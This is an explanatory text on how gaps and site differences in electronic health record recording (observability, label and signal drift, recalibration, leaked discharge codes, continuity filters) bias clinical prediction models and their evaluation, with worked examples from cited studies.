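GPs often enter a new patient's existing illnesses at the first visit. *Promises and pitfalls of electronic health record analysis* points out that a diabetes code from around that time may therefore mark either a new diagnosis or an old one. A model trained to predict new diabetes could learn that joining a practice is a risk factor.

One remedy is to ignore the date of any diagnosis that first appears soon after registration. *A Harmonised Approach to Curating Research-Ready Datasets*, which prepares British general practice data for research on lung disease, treats the date of onset as missing if the first mention falls within a year of registration. This also discards the dates of diseases that actually began in that year.

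Another remedy is to look back through several years of records and exclude anyone who already has the disease. Griffiths, O'Malley and colleagues (2013) explain in *Misclassification of incident conditions using claims data* that if the look-back period is too short, old cases are counted as new ones. How long it needs to be depends on the disease. In Canadian data, *The impact of lookback windows on the prevalence and incidence* found that three years of history caught at least 80% of the existing diabetes cases that 16 years caught. Liver disease and osteoarthritis needed nine years, perhaps because people with these conditions can go long periods without a visit that produces a code.

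Many hospital databases don't go back far enough to include every patient's original diagnosis. *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data* found that 54.6% of 3,689 cancer patients in a set of Japanese hospital records were diagnosed before their hospital's data began. Only 0.4% of these patients had a record of a cancer or immune drug within 30 days of diagnosis, compared with 14.8% of the newly diagnosed. Most of the earlier patients' treatment predates the database, but a model would count the missing records as a decision not to treat.

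### Observability

Observability is the share of a patient's care, or of outcome events, that one institution's record captures. Yan (2025), in *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models*, a Duke University dissertation, defines it for a yes-or-no outcome as the probability that the record shows the event if the event took place. This is the same quantity as recording sensitivity, and it has two parts:

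sensitivity = share of events treated here × share of these that staff record.

If a hospital treats 75% of its patients' strokes and codes 80% of those, its records contain 60% of the strokes. Better coding could raise that share to 75% at most.

A stroke treated elsewhere appears as a 0 in the data, the same value as for a patient who had no stroke. Ordinary missing data are easier to deal with, because a blood pressure that nobody measured leaves an empty cell, so an analyst can see that the value is missing.

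#### Equal risk, unequal capture

Health records often capture events more completely for some groups of patients than for others. Suppose people who live near a hospital and people who live far away have the same risk of readmission, but the distant patients are more often readmitted to other hospitals. The first hospital's records would then show a lower readmission rate for the distant patients.

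| | Nearby patients | Distant patients |
|---|---|---|
| Truly readmitted | 20% | 20% |
| Share of readmissions that the hospital sees | 90% | 60% |
| Recorded as readmitted | 18% | 12% |
| Average prediction if the model uses distance | 18% (2 points too low) | 12% (8 points too low) |
| Average prediction if it does not | 15% (5 points too low) | 15% (5 points too low) |

A model that uses distance gives distant patients lower predictions even though they are just as likely to be readmitted. If the hospital offers follow-up calls to patients with high predictions, fewer distant patients will get a call. Leaving distance out of the model treats the two groups alike, but only if the other inputs don't reveal where a patient lives. Even then, every prediction is still too low, and those for nearby patients are less accurate than before.

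Now suppose that the hospital records every readmission and that distant patients really do have a lower risk, 12% against 18%. The records would look the same, but the model that uses distance would be right. The developer cannot tell from the hospital's own data which situation applies.

The usual checks can favour the wrong model. In the table's example, the model that uses distance looks perfectly calibrated in both groups because its predictions match the recorded rates of 18% for nearby patients and 12% for distant ones. The fairer model appears to underestimate the risk of nearby patients and overestimate that of distant ones.

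#### When to include the variable

Yan and three co-workers studied this choice in simulations first published in 2022 and included in the dissertation. They considered any variable that might affect capture, such as distance, age or ethnicity. They generated the true outcome and then decided at random whether the record captured it, with the variable affecting either step or both. They trained one model with the variable and one without, and compared the predictions with the true risks, which are known only in a simulation.

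Including the variable made the errors in the two groups more alike if it affected only the true risk, but less alike if it affected only capture. In one simulation, the record captured nearly all events in one group and about 27% in the other. Including the variable shrank the apparent calibration gap between the groups from 37 percentage points to almost zero, even though the model that included it was more biased. The gap in AUROC was 0.152 with or without the variable, so it did not reveal the added bias.

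Many variables affect both a patient's risk of disease and the chance that the health record captures it. In Yan's example, age may change both the chance of catching Covid-19 and the chance that an infection is severe enough to be noticed. In the simulations, it was generally better to include a variable that raised both risk and capture, and to leave out one that raised risk but strongly lowered capture.

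If a model without the variable gives both groups the same average prediction, its errors differ between them by the full difference in true risk. Adding the variable subtracts the recorded difference in risk from this gap, so it helps only if the recorded difference is in the same direction as the true one and less than twice as large. Suppose 30% of older patients and 20% of younger ones have an event. If the record captures 80% of the events in older patients and 90% in younger ones, the recorded rates are 24% and 18%, and including age helps. If it captures only half of the events in older patients, the recorded rates are 15% and 18%, and including age does harm. But a developer has to know the true risks to apply this rule.

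The researchers also built a readmission model from one hospital's discharges in 2018 and 2019. Adding a variable for living in the hospital's county reduced the apparent calibration gap between local and non-local patients from 1.8 to 1.0 percentage points. They consider the model without this variable less biased because they assume that living nearby affects only what the hospital's records capture. This assumption may be wrong, since people who travel a long way to a large hospital may have more complicated illnesses.

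### Estimating observability with outside data

To find out how much its records miss, a hospital needs a source that covers care elsewhere. Linking the two sources patient by patient is often impossible for legal or privacy reasons. Yan, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the observability of an outcome from an electronic health record*, developed a method that only compares rates:

observability = recorded rate at the hospital ÷ true rate among its patients.

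The hospital knows the first rate. To estimate the second, the researchers take an outside dataset that records every event and reweight it to resemble the hospital's patients. A statistical model estimates the probability e that a patient with given characteristics comes from the outside data, and each outside patient gets a weight of (1 − e)/e. A patient with an e of 0.8 counts a quarter as much as one with an e of 0.5.

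One study estimated observability, the share of readmissions that a health system's own records capture, for Medicare patients with kidney failure. It compared 5,564 stays at Duke's hospitals with 53,009 stays in insurance claims from across North Carolina. Duke's records showed a readmission after 25.1% of stays. The claims showed one after 30.5%, or 27.4% after reweighting, so the estimated observability was 0.251/0.274, or about 92%.

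Duke's records captured an estimated 98% of readmissions for men and 84% for women. The recorded readmission rates were nearly the same for both, but the estimated true rates were 25.3% for men and 30.5% for women. By ethnicity, the records captured an estimated 93% of readmissions for Black patients, 80% for White patients and 57% for Hispanic patients. The Hispanic estimate is based on only 93 stays, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 31% to 84%. The ethnic pattern may also be specific to Duke. Among older adults nationally, Black patients accounted for 11.5% of readmissions to the same hospital but 13.5% to 14.8% of those to a different one, which suggests that hospitals in general capture readmissions slightly less well for Black patients than for others.

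The method assumes that patients who look alike in the two sources have the same true risk, and differences in coding could undermine this. Before reweighting, 39.2% of the Duke stays and 0.8% of the claims had a code in the category for ordinary high blood pressure. The patients can't have differed that much, so the reweighting may partly have matched coding habits instead of health.

The estimates may also be too high. Yan tested the method on simulated outcomes for patients drawn from the real data. When the true observability was 80%, the estimates averaged 90%, and when it was 100%, they averaged 113%, which is impossible. If the Duke estimate is too high by the same proportion, the true figure is about 81%, closer to what we would expect from the national readmission data.

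#### Predicting outcomes that lie in the future

The dissertation also tests a way to train models on outcomes that are incomplete for a different reason. To predict deaths within a year, a developer normally has to wait a year for the labels. Yan and colleagues instead combined earlier patients, whose outcomes were fully known, with recent patients who had been followed for only a few months. They trained a neural network to represent the two groups similarly and to predict a high risk of death for the recent patients who had already died.

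For emergency patients in 2021, a model trained only on 2018 data had an AUROC of 0.869. The new method reached 0.909 with 90 days of follow-up, about the same as a model trained on the full year (0.907). For autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and related conditions in young children, the new method's AUROC was 0.813 with six months of follow-up, compared with 0.818 for full follow-up.

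These results don't show that the method can recover events treated elsewhere. The researchers hid the later outcomes themselves and had a complete older cohort to learn from. But a hospital whose current records lack strokes treated elsewhere probably lacks them in its older records too. The step that used the known cases could also make predicted risks too high.

### Measuring continuity of care

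Researchers measure in several ways how much of a patient's care stays within one system. *Continuity and Completeness of Electronic Health Record Data*, which compared Taiwanese hospital records with national insurance claims, used two measures. It counted a record as continuous if the patient had at least one visit or prescription in every 90-day period, and it measured completeness as the number of visits in the hospital's records divided by the number in the claims. A patient who comes to the hospital every two months but sees a local doctor every week would have a continuous but far from complete record.

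Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*, studied what incomplete records do to predictions. They linked the records of two Massachusetts hospital networks to Medicare claims for people aged 65 or over with cardiovascular conditions or medicines. One network's 180,950 patients served for training and the other's 103,061 for testing. An existing algorithm predicted each patient's continuity from signs of regular primary care, such as routine visits, screening tests and repeated appointments with the same doctor. The researchers put the top fifth in a high-continuity group and everyone else in a low-continuity group, and built separate models for each. In the test network they found:

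| | Low continuity | High continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or stroke within a year, hospital records only | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Heart attack or stroke within a year, records and claims | 26.8% | 20.0% |
| Share of these captured by hospital records | 28% | 60% |
| Death within a year, records and claims | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| AUROC for heart attack or stroke, judged by hospital records | 0.750 | 0.835 |
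| AUROC for heart attack or stroke, judged by records and claims | 0.659 | 0.802 |

The low-continuity patients had more heart attacks and strokes than the other group, but so many of these were treated elsewhere that the patients appeared to have fewer in the hospital records. The claims are also an imperfect standard. A one-year rate of 26.8% is very high, so some of the codes probably refer to earlier events.

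Testing the low-continuity model against the hospital's own labels raised its AUROC from 0.659 to 0.750. A model can do well on such a test partly by predicting who will come to this hospital when they fall ill. For deaths, which the records captured much better, the choice of labels made almost no difference (AUROC 0.744 and 0.743).

Kar and colleagues attribute the better performance in the high-continuity group mainly to its more complete records. But the two groups contained different patients, and some of the gap in performance may arise because sicker patients with scattered care are harder to rank by risk.

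### Keeping only patients with complete records

Kar and colleagues suggest that researchers who can't link records to claims use the algorithm to select patients with high continuity. In their test network, this would have raised the share of heart attacks and strokes captured in the records from 33% to 60%. It would also have removed four-fifths of the patients and lowered the cohort's one-year death rate from 8.1% to 4.5%. A model built on the remaining patients might suit people with a regular doctor, but the study didn't test one on the patients who were left out.

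Which patients remain in a dataset depends on the kind of filter used. Requiring a certain amount of data favours sicker patients, as Rusanov and colleagues found. The continuity algorithm instead selects patients on evidence of routine primary care, and in Massachusetts it favoured people who were less likely to die.

Filters can also change a dataset's ethnic make-up. Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, applied 19 common filters one at a time to four datasets covering about 12 million people. At Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital system, requiring at least one recorded medicine left 33% of patients in the dataset, and requiring six years of records left 18%. At Columbia University's medical centre in New York, the same filters left 35% and 44% respectively.

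At Cedars-Sinai, 16 of the 19 filters removed significantly more Black patients than White patients in relative terms. At Columbia, American Indian and Alaska Native patients were affected most, although 10 of the filters affected non-Hispanic patients more than Hispanic ones. In All of Us, which deliberately recruits from under-represented groups, most groups lost similar shares. The number of filters with significant differences doesn't measure how large the losses were.

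The comparison also leaves out patients of unknown race, whom the filters were most likely to remove. They made up 36% of patients at Cedars-Sinai and 60% at Columbia. Acitores Cortina and colleagues recommend using only the filters a study needs and reporting the size of each group before and after filtering. They did not train prediction models, so their study doesn't show how much removing patients would change a model's errors.

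Passing most of these filters doesn't show that a record is complete. A patient with a diagnosis, a prescription and six years of visits at one hospital may still have had a heart attack treated at another.

### Linked claims and shared records

Insurance claims fill many of the gaps because they cover every hospital that bills the insurer. Kar and colleagues linked 98.7% of their patients to claims. But their method required people to be on traditional Medicare, which excludes the majority of beneficiaries, who are now in Medicare Advantage. Claims also reflect the payment and coding habits of whoever submitted them, so linking finds more events but doesn't make every diagnosis correct.

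Hospitals are also sharing more records directly. The share of US hospitals that could electronically send, receive and find outside records and integrate them into their own rose from 46% in 2018 to 76% in 2025, according to *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals*, from ONC, the federal office for health information technology. However, in 2023, 71% of hospitals had routine access to outside information but only 42% said their clinicians routinely used it, according to ONC's *Interoperable Exchange of Patient Health Information Among U.S. Hospitals* (2024). Only 17% sent care summaries to most or all mental health and addiction services, so diagnoses may be especially slow to pass between hospitals and those services.

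The US government is building a national network for exchanging health records, the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA). In June 2026 the health department (HHS) announced that the number of records exchanged through TEFCA had grown from 10 million to more than a billion in less than a year. The veterans' and military health systems joined in November, and the network includes more than 110,000 clinical sites (Pennic, *HHS Welcomes VA and Defense Health to TEFCA to Unify Care*, 2026). Many organisations are still outside it. In 2025 surveys, just over 40% of hospitals said they took part (ONC, *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals' Awareness of and Plans to Participate*), as did 22% of the regional and other organisations that exchange health information (Healthcare Innovation, *Survey*, 2026).

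None of these figures measures how many outside diagnoses end up in the data that developers use. A doctor may read another hospital's discharge letter without adding its diagnoses to the problem list, and a developer's dataset may leave out imported documents. Exchanging records also helps less with patients who don't come back. If a hospital requests outside records only when a patient arrives for treatment, it will learn about the earlier strokes of patients who return, but its records will show no stroke for a patient who has gone elsewhere since having one.

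## How a change in recording becomes a prediction error

Missed tests, payment rules, coding habits and care at other hospitals all affect a model by the same route. They change the chance that an ill person's record shows the disease, or the chance that a healthy person's record does. For patients with characteristics x at one site, meaning one institution in one period, these chances combine with the true risk as follows:

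P(Y=1 given x, site) = sensitivity(x, site) × P(D=1 given x, site) + (1 − specificity(x, site)) × P(D=0 given x, site).

*Corrected ROC analysis for misclassified binary outcomes* (Zawistowski, Sussman and colleagues, 2017) uses the same equation for outcomes taken from health records. The left side is the recorded risk, which a model trained on the records estimates. Suppose x describes 70-year-olds with diabetes who see a doctor twice a year, and 30% of them have heart failure. If the site records heart failure in 60% of those who have it and wrongly in 2% of those who don't, the recorded risk is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7, or 19.4%. Even with unlimited data, the model would estimate 19.4% instead of 30%.

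Two sites can differ in four ways. The patients may differ, for example because one town is older, which changes how many people have each x but not their risk given x. The disease may differ, so that people with the same x have a different true risk. Label drift may change the label's sensitivity or specificity, and signal drift may give the same person a different x. The last three can look the same in the data, because each can change the recorded risk of patients with a given x.

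### Two hospitals with the same patients

Suppose hospitals A and B each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a certain disease. Both record the disease with 99% specificity, but A records it in 80% of the patients who have it and B in only 40%. This gap is modest compared with some of those between SickKids and Stanford. A developer trains a model at A, where its predictions match the record, and then uses it at B.

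| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly ill | 100 | 100 |
| Ill and recorded | 80 | 40 |
| Healthy but recorded as ill | 9 | 9 |
| Recorded prevalence | 8.9% | 4.9% |
| Apparent positive predictive value in a flagged group, 40% of whom are ill | 32.6% | 16.6% |
| AUROC judged by the record, if the true AUROC is 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The patients are the same, so the average prediction is 8.9% at both hospitals, slightly below the 10% of patients who are ill. At B, only 4.9% of patients have the diagnosis on record, so the model appears to overpredict 1.8-fold. Staff at B who checked the flagged patients against the record would conclude that five out of six alerts were false, when the true figure is three out of five.

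The AUROC falls because the recorded groups are mixed. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) describes wrongly labelled data in this way, with each recorded class as a blend of true cases and true non-cases. At A, 90% of the recorded cases and 2% of the recorded non-cases are ill. At B, the shares are 82% and 6%. If we pick a recorded case and a recorded non-case who are both ill, or both healthy, the model has only an even chance of ranking the recorded case higher. This gives

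recorded AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5),

where a is the share of recorded cases who are ill and b is the share of recorded non-cases who are ill. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses an equivalent relation for documents with unreliable labels. For hospital B the sum is 0.5 + (0.816 − 0.063) × 0.3, or 0.73.

Halving the sensitivity nearly halves the recorded prevalence but lowers the AUROC by only 0.03. False positives lower the AUROC more when a disease is uncommon. If A's specificity fell from 99% to 95%, with sensitivity still at 80%, the recorded AUROC would drop from 0.76 to 0.69, because 45 healthy people would be recorded as cases alongside the 80 true cases. Zawistowski and colleagues also found that correcting for wrong labels during training doesn't remove this bias, since the test labels are still wrong.

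The formula holds only if whether a diagnosis is recorded is unrelated to the model's score, both among the ill and among the healthy. This is a strong assumption, because doctors probably record severe cases more often and a decent model probably gives those cases higher scores. That would raise the recorded AUROC.

### Recalibrating to a worse record

When a model overpredicts at a new hospital, developers usually recalibrate it, adjusting its predictions to match how often the outcome is recorded there. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) gives the standard advice that models need recalibrating after a change in prevalence. This is right if the disease really is rarer at the new hospital. But at hospital B, recalibration would lower the average predicted risk from 8.9% to 4.9%, moving it further from the true 10%.

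Suppose both hospitals offer a confirmatory test to anyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%. A patient reaches that threshold at a true risk of about 24% with the original model, but about 49% after the model is recalibrated to B's record. For someone with a true risk of 40%, the prediction would drop from 32.6% to 16.6%, and they would no longer be offered the test. The recalibrated model would still look excellent when evaluated against B's own record. If fewer tests then led to fewer diagnoses, B's sensitivity would fall further, and the next recalibration would lower the predictions again.

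Changing only the codes used to define an outcome substantially shifted a model's predicted risks in data from Dutch general practices. *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* followed 89,491 patients, 6,736 of whom had a first major cardiovascular event. The main model counted events by both diagnosis and medication codes. When the researchers trained a model on events defined by diagnosis codes alone, its predicted risks were systematically too low in the validation set, with a calibration intercept of 0.84, where 0 is ideal. The broader definition is also imperfect, because a prescription can be a poor guide to whether an event took place.

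A developer can't tell from the recorded total whether to recalibrate. If B recorded as thoroughly as A and only 4.9% of its patients were ill, its record would show the same 4.9%, and recalibration would be correct. The developer needs outside evidence, such as an audit of patients' charts, to determine whether B has less illness or records it less completely.

### Where the standard terms mislead

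Machine-learning researchers have names for differences between training data and the data a model later meets. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the risk for a given x stays the same. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but cases still look like cases and non-cases like non-cases. In concept shift, the risk for a given x changes. The names fit the four differences between sites only loosely:

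| What differs between sites | Example | Closest standard term |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | One hospital's patients are older | Covariate shift |
| Disease | The disease is more common but has the same symptoms | Label shift |
| Disease | The same characteristics carry a different true risk | Concept shift |
| Recording of the label | Staff code fewer of the cases | Concept shift, but it can pass for label shift |
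| Recording of the inputs | A clinic starts to ask about vaccinations | Often none |

These definitions treat Y as the outcome of interest, with no separate D behind it, so concept shift covers changes that call for opposite responses. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists changes in diagnostic criteria, clinical guidelines and outcome definitions among the causes of concept shift. A model should learn the new risk when a new treatment makes a disease less deadly, but it should ignore a change in recorded diagnoses that occurs because a hospital lost half its coders. Changes in disease and changes in recording can also happen together. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches on chest X-rays, which might have counted as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as Covid-19 pneumonia afterwards, when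 there was both a new disease and a new diagnosis for doctors to choose from.

Label drift can also fit the definition of label shift almost perfectly. The recorded prevalence falls by nearly half between A and B. If A's doctors record a random 80% of ill patients and B's a random 40%, the recorded cases at the two hospitals look much alike. The recorded non-cases barely differ either, since even at B only 6% of them are ill. A developer who compared the two hospitals would see a rarer outcome with unchanged cases and non-cases, diagnose label shift, and adjust the model to the new prevalence, which is the harmful recalibration described above.

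In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) use a more useful term, annotation shift, for when people in two places would tend to label the same image differently. They consider it roughly equivalent to concept shift and see no clear solution unless developers can make assumptions about how the labelling changed. Otherwise, someone may have to relabel at least part of the data.

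Some labels cause what an image shows, while others are people's interpretations of it. Skin cancer confirmed by biopsy causes a mole's appearance, whereas a doctor labels a mole "suspicious" after looking at it. Diagnosis codes often combine both kinds. Kidney disease lowers the eGFR, but a doctor also reads the eGFR before deciding whether to enter a code. A model that predicts the code from the eGFR therefore learns about both kidney disease and how doctors at that hospital react to the number.

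### When visits affect both the label and the model

The two-hospital example assumed that recording was unrelated to the model's score. This assumption fails if patients who visit often are more likely to have a diagnosis recorded and the model uses the number of visits as an input.

Suppose a blood marker predicts a disease and visit frequency does not. Each hospital has four groups of 1,000 patients, and neither hospital records false cases. Hospital A finds the disease only when patients come in for another reason, so it records 90% of ill frequent visitors and 10% of ill rare visitors. Hospital B invites everyone for a check and records half of the ill patients in every group.

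| Group of 1,000 | Truly ill | Recorded at A | Recorded at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High marker, many visits | 160 | 144 | 80 |
| High marker, few visits | 160 | 16 | 80 |
| Low marker, many visits | 40 | 36 | 20 |
| Low marker, few visits | 40 | 4 | 20 |

A model trained at A on both inputs will rank the groups by A's recorded rates. It puts frequent visitors with a low marker above infrequent visitors with a high one, although the infrequent visitors are four times as likely to be ill. Its AUROC at A is 0.79 against recorded diagnoses but 0.58 against the true condition. At B, its AUROC against recorded diagnoses is also 0.58, so the model appears to perform worse there. But it predicted the true condition no better at A, where its higher AUROC came from predicting who would receive a diagnosis.

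A model that used only the marker would have a true AUROC of 0.67. Measured against hospital A's records, its AUROC would be 0.66, and a developer there would reject it in favour of the worse model. The overall rate of recorded illness would not reveal the problem, because it is 5% at both hospitals.

Kar and colleagues' model for patients with scattered care showed a milder version of this, since its AUROC was higher when measured against the hospital's own labels than against the fuller labels that included insurance claims. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that because health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, algorithms can reproduce existing errors and even magnify them. In the example above, A's doctors miss most of the ill people who rarely visit, and the model's predictions would then discourage them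 from looking for those people.

### True and measured performance

A model's true performance at a new site can hold up or fall, and so can its measured performance. All four combinations are possible:

| | Measured performance kept | Measured performance lost |
|---|---|---|
| True performance kept | A retinal model, once adapted to a new scanner | A well-calibrated model at a hospital that records fewer cases |
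| True performance lost | A model that decides who gets tested | The same retinal model before it was adapted |

The retinal model read three-dimensional eye scans and recommended whether to refer the patient to a specialist. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, report that its error rate was 5.5% on the original type of scanner and 46% on another type. After its developers retrained the part that interpreted the raw image, the error rate on the new scanner was 3%. In this case the measurements were more or less reliable, so they correctly showed that the model had failed on the new scanner and that retraining had fixed it.

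Measured performance can be too low when the record misses events. Zawistowski and colleagues studied a model that predicted hospital admission for more than a million US veterans. The veterans' health system had no record of some admissions to outside hospitals, so patients the model had rightly scored as high-risk could count as errors, which made the model look less accurate than it was. The researchers used Medicare data, which included those admissions for some patients, to estimate how many were missing.

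It is more dangerous when true performance falls and the measurements don't show it. Suppose everyone at hospital A has a confirmatory test, and a model flags 86 of every 100 ill patients. At hospital B it flags only 60. B's doctors test everyone the model flags and find those 60, but they find only 10 of the other 40. B's record then contains 70 cases, 60 of them flagged, so the model again appears to catch 86%. *Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy* describes this problem in trials of screening tests. Ill people who aren't diagnosed during the trial aren't counted as cases, so the test seems to catch a larger share of cases than it does. The error in specificity is usually negligible, because a few missed cases make little difference among so many healthy people.

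### Inputs that change their meaning

Signal drift can cause errors even if the outcome label is perfect. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a US healthcare provider whose records showed a Covid-19 vaccination for 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for the virus. According to public health data, between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region were vaccinated. Many people had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or mass vaccination site that didn't report it to the provider. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded share would jump without any change in patients' health.

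Suppose 80% of patients are vaccinated, and 4% of them develop a severe infection, compared with 8% of unvaccinated patients. If only half of the vaccinations are recorded, the patients without a recorded vaccination include both vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and 5.3% of them develop a severe infection. A model trained on these records therefore predicts a 5.3% risk for patients with no recorded vaccination. Once the new form captures every vaccination, that group contains only unvaccinated people. Their risk is 8%, but the model still predicts 5.3%.

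The effect of a change in recording depends on whether the record distinguishes "no" from "unknown". If it does, a model that uses this information faces only covariate shift, provided the gaps are random or depend only on facts that the record always contains. Diagnosis codes usually show both "no" and "unknown" as 0. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton prove that the problem is then neither covariate shift nor label shift, and that a linear model can do worse at the new site than predicting the average for everyone. They can correct a model without outcome data from the new site by comparing how often each input appears at the two sites, but they assume that the underlying patients are the same and that each input goes missing purely at random. The second assumption is unlikely to hold for codes that depend on visits.

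Poor recording of inputs can also hide poor recording of outcomes. Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals have diabetes, and heart failure develops in 16% of them and 4% of the others, or 10% overall. Hospital A codes all the diabetes and 80% of the heart failure, so a model trained on its records predicts a risk of 12.8% for patients with a diabetes code and 3.2% for those without one. Hospital B codes only half of the diabetes, so the model's average prediction there falls to 5.6%. If B also codes only 56% of its heart failure, the recorded rate is 5.6% too. The model then looks well calibrated on average at B, even though its average prediction is little more than half the true risk.

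#### Codes from the end of the stay

An input can also be present in the data used to train and test a model but missing when the model makes a prediction in practice. Hospital codes are a common example, because staff finalise them after discharge. In research data they appear alongside the patient's age and blood results, as if they had been available from the start. This is a form of leakage, which means training a model on information that won't be available in practice.

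Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, showed how much using diagnostic codes from the same stay can inflate a model's results. They trained three types of model to predict death in hospital from these codes alone, using 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database, of which 2.0% ended in death. On patients kept out of training, the AUROCs were 0.971 to 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used many other inputs.

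The most influential codes explain the result. In the logistic regression, the odds ratio for death was 220 for cardiac arrest, 113 for brain death and 98 for palliative care. Predicting death after brain death has been coded is of no use to a doctor. Another model also relied on a code for a superficial eye injury. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors document such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable, so the code may have been a sign of low risk.

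They then reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, choosing those with the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted something during the same admission, 37 (40%) used the codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases explains that the codes are assigned after discharge. Some of these 37 models may still be useful, since doctors know about some of the coded conditions, such as long-standing diabetes, on the day of admission. The researchers also didn't rerun their models with only the codes available at the time, so we don't know how far the AUROC would fall. They suspect that private hospital datasets with poorer documentation have the same problem at least as often, but they couldn't check.

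A held-back test set can't reveal the leak because it contains the same late codes. US records have a flag for conditions that were present on admission, but coders add it after they assign the code, so it also comes too late. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to choose the moment of prediction in advance and to use only data the software had stored by then. They also want papers to state when each type of input becomes available. Codes from earlier admissions may be stored in time, although hospitals sometimes revise those too during disputes with insurers.

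### Separating the disease from the hospital

Doctors have long known that models tend to perform worse at new sites. Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease in 1961, and it failed on data from elsewhere. Twenty years later Tim de Dombal, another pioneer of computer-aided diagnosis, doubted that a program built at one site could work at others. Lasko and colleagues argue that developers should still expect this problem, even when they train a model very carefully.

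Developers can control some of the causes. A model may have learned chance patterns in its training data or relied on leaked information, or the new site may define a variable differently. People may also use the model for a question it wasn't built to answer. For example, a 1997 model predicted whether patients with pneumonia would survive with usual hospital care. It predicted a low risk for patients with asthma, who did well because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. The prediction was sound for patients in hospital, but using it to decide whom to send home would have endangered people with asthma.

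Other causes are part of how care works. Lasko and colleagues describe a chain from the causes of a disease, through the disease itself, to its effects on the body. Records contain observations, such as blood results, scans, codes and notes, but rarely any part of this chain directly, and each site decides in its own way what to observe, when and how. A powerful model can infer from such details which hospital, machine or doctor a patient had, and use this to improve its predictions. Lasko and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, because a radiologist also wants to know who ordered a scan and why. They also don't think developers should simply remove every input that varies between sites, since in medicine nearly all inputs do.

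They propose splitting the model in two. A Process Model, trained separately at each site, would use the local record to estimate the underlying causes and effects of disease. A Disease Model, which all sites could share, would make predictions from those estimates. For kidney disease, the Process Model might combine blood results, codes and the timing of tests into an estimate of how well the kidneys work. The Disease Model would then predict heart failure from that estimate, without needing information about how the hospital assigns codes.

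The retinal model is their best evidence, because its developers had divided it in this way and had to retrain only the first part for the new scanner. But the developers knew that the first part should find the layers of tissue in the eye, and they could label those layers by hand. Few diseases in health records have such clearly defined features to label. Another project extracted 2,000 hidden variables from a large set of records and used them to predict liver transplants ten years ahead. The strongest predictors matched the leading causes of the most common type of liver cancer, in the right order, which is encouraging but doesn't test the model at a second hospital. In 2023 Lasko and colleagues knew of no full implementation of their strategy. They accept that retraining or fine-tuning a single model at each site can work well. The main advantage they claim for the split is that hospitals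 could share and study what the Disease Model learns.

The proposal does not fully solve the problem of labels, because it assumes that once the causes and effects of the disease are known, the outcome label no longer depends on the site. That may be true of a biopsy result, but not of a diagnosis code at hospitals A and B, where equally ill patients have an 80% chance of getting the code at one and a 40% chance at the other. The Process Model could correct for signal drift, but a Disease Model trained on A's codes would still learn A's recording habits.

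### Drawing the change before choosing a remedy

In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) want developers to work out what might change between sites before deciding how to deal with it. They begin with an imaginary sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where its inputs have a different distribution. Investigators try a standard remedy for covariate shift, giving more weight to the training patients who resemble the new ones. This barely helps because the two hospitals' monitors give different readings for the same patient, so the investigators should have calibrated the monitors instead.

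Butler and colleagues' framework has four stages. First, developers choose the outcome, the inputs and the places where the model will be used. Second, they draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it affects, and add a square for the site with arrows to whatever differs between sites. Third, they check whether enough stable information remains for useful predictions. Finally, they pick a method. To help developers think of possible differences between sites, the framework groups them into changes in the population, in how institutions select, treat and measure patients, and in what a diagnosis means.

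In one example from Butler and colleagues, a model predicts severe dementia within two years from a biomarker and from prescriptions for donepezil, a dementia drug. One clinic prescribes the drug only when symptoms are advanced, so a prescription there means severe dementia is near. Another prescribes it at the first signs, so a model from the first clinic would greatly overestimate risk for the second clinic's patients. The graph has an arrow from the clinic to the prescription but none to the biomarker, which suggests dropping the prescription from the model. If data from the new clinic are available, developers could instead keep it and reweight the data. They add that an unstable input may be worth keeping if it does little harm at the new site, though this is hard to know in advance.

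In another example, heart failure and severe asthma are assumed to be unrelated in the general population, but either can put a person in hospital. At a hospital with strict admission rules, patients without asthma must have had worse heart failure to be admitted, so asthma appears to protect against readmission. This apparent benefit would change at a hospital that admits people more freely. Developers can correct for this by weighting each patient by the inverse of their chance of admission, but to estimate that chance they need data on people who weren't admitted.

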